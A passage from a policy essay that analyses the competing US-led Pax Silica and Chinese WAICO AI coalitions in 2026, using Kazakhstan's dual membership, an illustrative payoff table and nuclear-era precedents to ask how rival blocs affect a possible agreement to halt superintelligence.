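There is no public confirmation that Washington sent the letter. The draft was undated, and the State Department refused to comment on it. A week after the leak, the department had not publicly adopted the letter's position, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). In mid-September, RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* described Washington as signalling that dual membership might not be possible. But on 22 October Kazakhstan was still the only country in both groups (RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*).

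Chinese analysts replied sharply in the state-run Global Times. In *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies accused Washington of drawing a "digital curtain" to split the world market. Li argued that most economies would lose from having to choose sides, and that countries want a multipolar world in which no single power dictates the rules for chips. Hu Qimu added that American AI needs industrial customers to make money, and that China's factories are an important source of them.

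China's official argument for WAICO is that AI should benefit everyone. Xi Jinping presented the organization at a conference as a response to the Global South's call, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres said there that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)).

China seems more relaxed than the United States about countries joining both coalitions, since there is no sign that it has asked any country to leave Pax Silica. But China loses little by allowing this, because a country that already depends on American chips would probably turn down any Chinese offer that required it to give them up. China has also used its near-monopolies in critical minerals to retaliate during the tariff war, so its commitment to open supply chains has limits.

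In mid-November, the United States, India and eight other Pax Silica partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity (Open Magazine, *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*; Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). The signatories will set up five working groups to coordinate protection of strategic technologies and infrastructure, but they imposed no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) mentions a proposed $250 million fund and questions about who will pay for it.

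Ten is fewer than half of the 25 governments that had signed the original declaration by August. This may be a sign that governments become choosier as commitments become more specific. It's weak evidence, though, because others may sign later and the new declaration is still fairly undemanding.

The understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reportedly reached in Shenzhen the same month didn't address which coalition other countries may join.

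### What Kazakhstan gained

Kazakhstan has a lot to bargain with. It mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of what American civilian reactor operators received that year, second only to Canada. It also produces copper, titanium and other metals used in electronics and power systems, and a mining company there plans to produce gallium, which is used in some chips. The Times of Central Asia describes the double membership as part of Kazakhstan's long-standing "multi-vector" foreign policy of working with competing powers without siding fully with any of them.

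Kazakhstan's AI plans rely heavily on American technology. Both of its national supercomputers use Nvidia's H200 chips, and its two main Kazakh-language models are built on weights that Meta published. In June 2026 the government signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American data centre developer, for a planned $10 billion site with 100,000 AI chips. On 2 October, seven weeks after the draft letter leaked, Firebird's local company and two Kazakh telecoms firms signed an initial agreement to build a data centre. China also supplies parts of several layers of the country's AI technology, according to RUSI. In Shanghai in July, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev sat beside Xi and spoke second, ahead of two prime ministers and Guterres.

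So by October, Kazakhstan had not visibly lost its American projects by joining WAICO. That doesn't mean double membership helped it, because Firebird signed its first agreements before Kazakhstan joined WAICO, and a developer looking for cheap power might have chosen the country anyway.

Export licences also give the United States more leverage over Kazakhstan than Pax Silica does. The first of the two supercomputers was delayed while Kazakhstan waited for an American export licence, and the United States could also delay the chips for the new site, whichever groups Kazakhstan belonged to. The benefits reserved for Pax Silica members look small by comparison. The whole $250 million fund, if it materialises, would equal 2.5% of the planned investment in that one site. Expelling Kazakhstan from the coalition would be mostly symbolic unless the United States also withheld licences, and withholding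 them would deprive American companies of a large customer.

If two coalitions compete by helping their members build data centres, they increase the number of states that a later safety agreement would have to bring in. Kazakhstan, for example, matters little to a halt on superintelligence today because it has few advanced chips. With 100,000 of them, including some of Nvidia's newest, it would be much closer to the countries whose membership the MIRI team calls vital.

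### How a rival offer raises the price

An example with invented numbers shows how competition affects a coalition that wants restraint. Suppose access to the American group's technology is worth 12 to a state and access to the Chinese group's is worth 8. Access to both is worth 15, less than the sum, because the two partly overlap. The state would lose 10 by promising to give up advanced AI development, whether it promised one group or both.

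| The state joins | Neither group demands restraint | Only the American group does | Both groups do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The American group | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| The Chinese group | 8 | 8 | −2 |
| Both | 15 | 5 | 5 |

If the American group were the only one, the state would accept restraint, because it would get 2 by joining and nothing by staying out. But if China also makes an offer without conditions, the state joins the Chinese group alone, because it can get 8 without giving up anything.

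To win the state back, the American group has to add something worth more than 3 if it allows double membership, and more than 6 if it insists that members leave the Chinese group. In this example, an ultimatum like the one in the draft letter would therefore double what the group has to add to secure the state's restraint. A coalition that mainly cared about safety might do better to let its members also belong to a rival group, as long as they kept their promise not to build dangerous systems. It would still have to worry about members passing its chips or secrets to the other side, which seems closer to Washington's concern.

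Competition also weakens the threat of expulsion. When neither group demands restraint, a state expelled from the American group loses 12 if it has no alternative, but only 7 (from 15 to 8) if it belongs to both groups.

Only the column in which neither group demands restraint resembles the situation in 2026. With these numbers, a state joins both groups if it can, as Kazakhstan did. If the Americans forced a choice, it would leave the Chinese group and lose 3. Kazakhstan hasn't left. It may doubt the threat, value the Chinese side more than this example assumes, or be waiting for an official demand. No state in either group has had to weigh membership against giving up advanced AI, so the episode isn't evidence of how much a state would actually lose by accepting restraint.

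The Cold War dispute over Egypt's Aswan High Dam is a clearer case of a threat failing because a rival stepped in. In December 1955 the United States and Britain offered to help pay for the dam, while Egypt was buying weapons from the Soviet bloc. The United States withdrew its offer in July 1956, partly out of annoyance at Egypt's dealings with the other side. Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal a week later, and the Soviet Union eventually financed the dam.

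Huawei's output is limited, so replacing American chips would be harder for China than replacing a loan was for the Soviet Union. China can replace American models much more easily with its own open-weight ones. A coalition competing with China would therefore do better to rely on access to chips than on access to models, at least until Chinese factories catch up.

Some states benefit more from this competition than others. Kazakhstan has uranium and a useful location, so both superpowers have reason to court it. A small country with no minerals, chips or strategic position can threaten to join the other side, but both sides may care little. A country with many chips is valuable to both coalitions, so the states a safety agreement most needs would often be the ones with the most bargaining power.

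Rival coalitions can also compete by asking less of their members. Safety rules would be an obvious requirement to drop, because they burden the member and bring its patron no commercial advantage. The AI Opportunity Statement, which emphasizes light regulation, is consistent with this, but the Trump administration also opposed international AI rules for other reasons.

Barrett and Dannenberg's tipping model has only one coalition. With two coalitions, tipping could split the world into two stable blocs. The European Union and India could together have launched the middle-power agreement, but both have joined Pax Silica, while Brazil has joined WAICO. None of them has promised to stay out of a third group, though each now has partners it might not want to offend.

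### Could the two blocs strike one bargain?

Two organised blocs might be easier to bring into an agreement than 190 separate governments. The United States and China could negotiate the limits, and each could then press the states that depend on it to accept them. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to UN figures that Tanner and colleagues cite. If both demanded restraint in return for access to computing power, a state that refused would have almost no other source of it. In the example above, a state would get 5 by joining both groups and nothing by staying out.

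The United States and the Soviet Union led rival alliances, but both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading, including to some of each other's allies. In August 1967 they submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament conference in Geneva. From 1975 they also met with other suppliers to agree on common conditions for nuclear exports, which made it harder for a buyer to get easier terms from the rival side.

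The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an encouraging precedent for recruiting other states, but not for restraining the superpowers themselves. It let both superpowers keep their weapons and mainly restrained everyone else. A halt on superintelligence would first bind the states leading in AI, which have the most to give up. France and China, which was then outside both alliances, didn't join the treaty until 1992. The treaty opened for signature 19 years after the first Soviet nuclear test, and states may not have that long to reach an agreement on AI.

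The coalitions of 2026 would need major changes before they could support such a bargain. Pax Silica rests on a non-binding declaration, so the United States would have to get commitments from its partners one by one or through a new treaty. WAICO has a treaty, but it apparently covers only civilian AI. Kazakhstan has shown that neither leader can simply give its members orders. The longer the two groups spend building separate supply chains, the more companies on each side will profit from the division and lobby to keep it.

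Timing would be a problem even if both governments wanted the deal. If the American group adopted limits first, its members could do better by moving to the Chinese group until it adopted limits too, and the reverse would be true if China went first. So the two groups would need to start together. The Non-Proliferation Treaty dealt with this by taking effect only after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states had ratified it. An AI agreement could likewise require ratification by the United States, China and a set number of other states, though either Washington or Beijing could then block it by doing nothing.
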